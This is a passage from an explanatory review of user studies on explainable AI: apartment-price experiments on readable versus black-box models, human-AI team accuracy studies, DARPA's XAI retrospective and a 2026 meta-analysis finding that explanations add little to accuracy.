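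The workers practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The absolute difference between the model's prediction and the worker's guess at it shows how well the worker can predict the model. The absolute difference between the model's prediction and the worker's own estimate shows how closely the worker follows the model.

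Workers who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other workers followed the eight-feature black box, even though following it more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. Workers with a model were more accurate than those without one, but less accurate than the model itself.

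The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One apartment, which they made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. Workers who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than workers given a black-box model. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, workers who saw the weights again made larger errors than those with the black box, and workers without any model did best.

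This is surprising, because the weights made the fault visible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the weights to design the test. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted workers from the apartment's odd layout. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Workers who saw the weights could guess the model's inflated prediction quite well, and that guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price.

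The other experiments helped to separate these causes:

- The second, with 750 workers, used prices at a typical US level and gave much the same results.
- In the third, 1,000 workers estimated all the prices before they saw a model, then revised their estimates. Those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.
- The fourth, with 800 workers, left out the step of guessing the prediction, which removed that anchor. Workers who saw the weights still corrected the mistakes less. When a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

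Anchoring on an earlier guess therefore can't be the only cause, and the effect of the warning fits the idea that workers had overlooked the layout.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model, with a quantity called weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. It also made no significant difference whether the black box carried the label "Model" or "Human Expert".

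These workers received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and they used one simple model in one field. A bank's analyst might take more care. The results also don't contradict Rudin's claim that a readable model helps analysts find faults, since the researchers found this fault by reading the weights. But they are a reason not to expect everyone who uses the model to check it while making one decision after another. In the first two experiments, the readable eight-feature model, which put the most information on the screen, led to the worst guesses about the model and the largest errors in price.

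### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had often raised people's accuracy in recent experiments, but that the program would have done better by itself. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with help, while the program was right 87.0% of the time. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses has little reason to pair a doctor with a program unless the pair does better than either would alone.

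Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the program were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The program was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Workers earned a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one for reaching high accuracy. On the reviews, they could not earn the larger bonus just by following the program.

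Some workers had no help, some saw the program's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had marked as important, and for the test questions it was a short written argument.

On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the program's recommendation and its confidence. When the program also highlighted words for the recommended label, they were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, workers with help did better than either workers or the program alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence.

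The confidence figures were hard to improve on because, for each kind of review, the half of the recommendations with the lowest confidence contained seven of the program's eight mistakes. People can use a probability to decide when to check the program's answer, even though it doesn't explain why the program chose that answer. This is consistent with Miller's finding that probabilities make poor explanations.

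On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining only the recommended answer made workers more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, workers with explanations did about 5% better when the program was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes on those reviews, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that the workers had learned to rely on it less.

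The researchers also tried to reduce over-reliance by adding reasons for the second-best answer whenever the model's confidence was low. Workers then agreed less often with low-confidence recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Such recommendations are often correct, as 18 of 25 were on the reviews, so workers who became more sceptical of all of them could easily lose as much accuracy as they gained.

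A study that measured only the workers' satisfaction would have counted these adaptive explanations as a success. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them, with phrases picked out by a person rather than by LIME, said the program's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for test questions.

### What DARPA learned from its own studies

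By the end of DARPA's programme in 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in its teams' user studies, about 1,900 of them guided by researchers and about 10,800 unsupervised, for example on crowdsourcing sites. The retrospective by Gunning and colleagues gives no combined estimate of how much the explanations helped. Such a figure would have been hard to interpret because the teams had worked on many different problems instead of the common ones originally planned. The evaluators did develop a system for scoring the design of the studies on points such as the task, users, hypothesis and analysis.

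Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to another doctor, a patient and a medical review board, and they thought systems able to adapt in this way were still far off. They also mention a result from the Berkeley team. Users trusted a system more when it could take their advice than when it only gave explanations, though the added trust would be an improvement only if it was warranted.

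DARPA asked the psychology team to summarise theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model and test that model against the other teams' results. The team was unable to build the computational model and produced descriptive models instead. Clancey, who had analysed MYCIN's explanations decades earlier, records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he was a member of the team.

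The team came to think that users have to explore how a system behaves, especially in borderline cases, before they can judge when to trust it. A single explanation per decision gives them little chance to explore. In an experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on a question-answering model, workers learned more from seeing the model succeed and fail than from heat maps, which supports this view.

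### How much explanations add to a prediction

More recent reviews can draw on many more experiments. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) covers 65 user studies, but argues that researchers' evaluation methods are still rather technical and pay too little attention to what users need.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people classified something, and their accuracy was the share of decisions they got right. Haag expressed each effect as the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would be a difference of five points.

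| Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them, all studies | 0.09 |
| Same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Same, studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 |
| Same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

The first comparison counts everything the AI contributes, including its predictions, as an effect of the explanations. The second isolates what explanations add, as DARPA's condition without explanations was meant to do. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, explanations would add less than one point. The effect was not statistically significant in the most reliable studies, and when the high-risk studies were excluded, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

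The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for scores or highlights that mark important inputs, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag thinks an explanation has to fit the task. He cites a study by Herm on classifying medical images, in which explanations of why the program chose a label were associated with less mental effort and better performance than more demanding explanations. Counterfactuals may be more useful to someone exploring or learning than to someone sorting cases quickly. In an investment task studied by Bauer and colleagues, explanations changed which information people relied on and sometimes made their decisions worse.

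Average accuracy can also hide over-reliance, as in the invented example of 100 cases, and Haag's analysis doesn't separate decisions where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. It also leaves out studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people learn. Its comparison groups mix AI systems that displayed their confidence with others that didn't. If displaying confidence alone helps as much as Bansal and colleagues found, explanations would probably look better when compared only with systems that didn't display it.

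### When the explanation is a written argument

Haag's three kinds of explanation do not include the free-form reasons that language models now write. The admission-test experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a useful guide here, although people wrote its explanations. The researchers took arguments for the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote similar ones for the wrong answers, so the program could show a sensible-looking reason for any recommendation, as a language model can. When the program was wrong, workers who saw only the argument for its choice did worse than those who saw only its confidence.

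A written argument can still help a reader who has an independent way to judge it. The people in He and colleagues' study could not see the image, but they could judge each explanation by a score for its quality.

The warning about unusual apartments similarly directed people to the cases that needed a second look, and the confidence figures on the reviews could do the same. Neither gave people another reason to agree with the model. Asking people for an estimate before showing them the prediction may also help, because they then have to examine the case themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend this based on their third experiment, but no group in that experiment saw the model first, so the benefit still needs a direct test.
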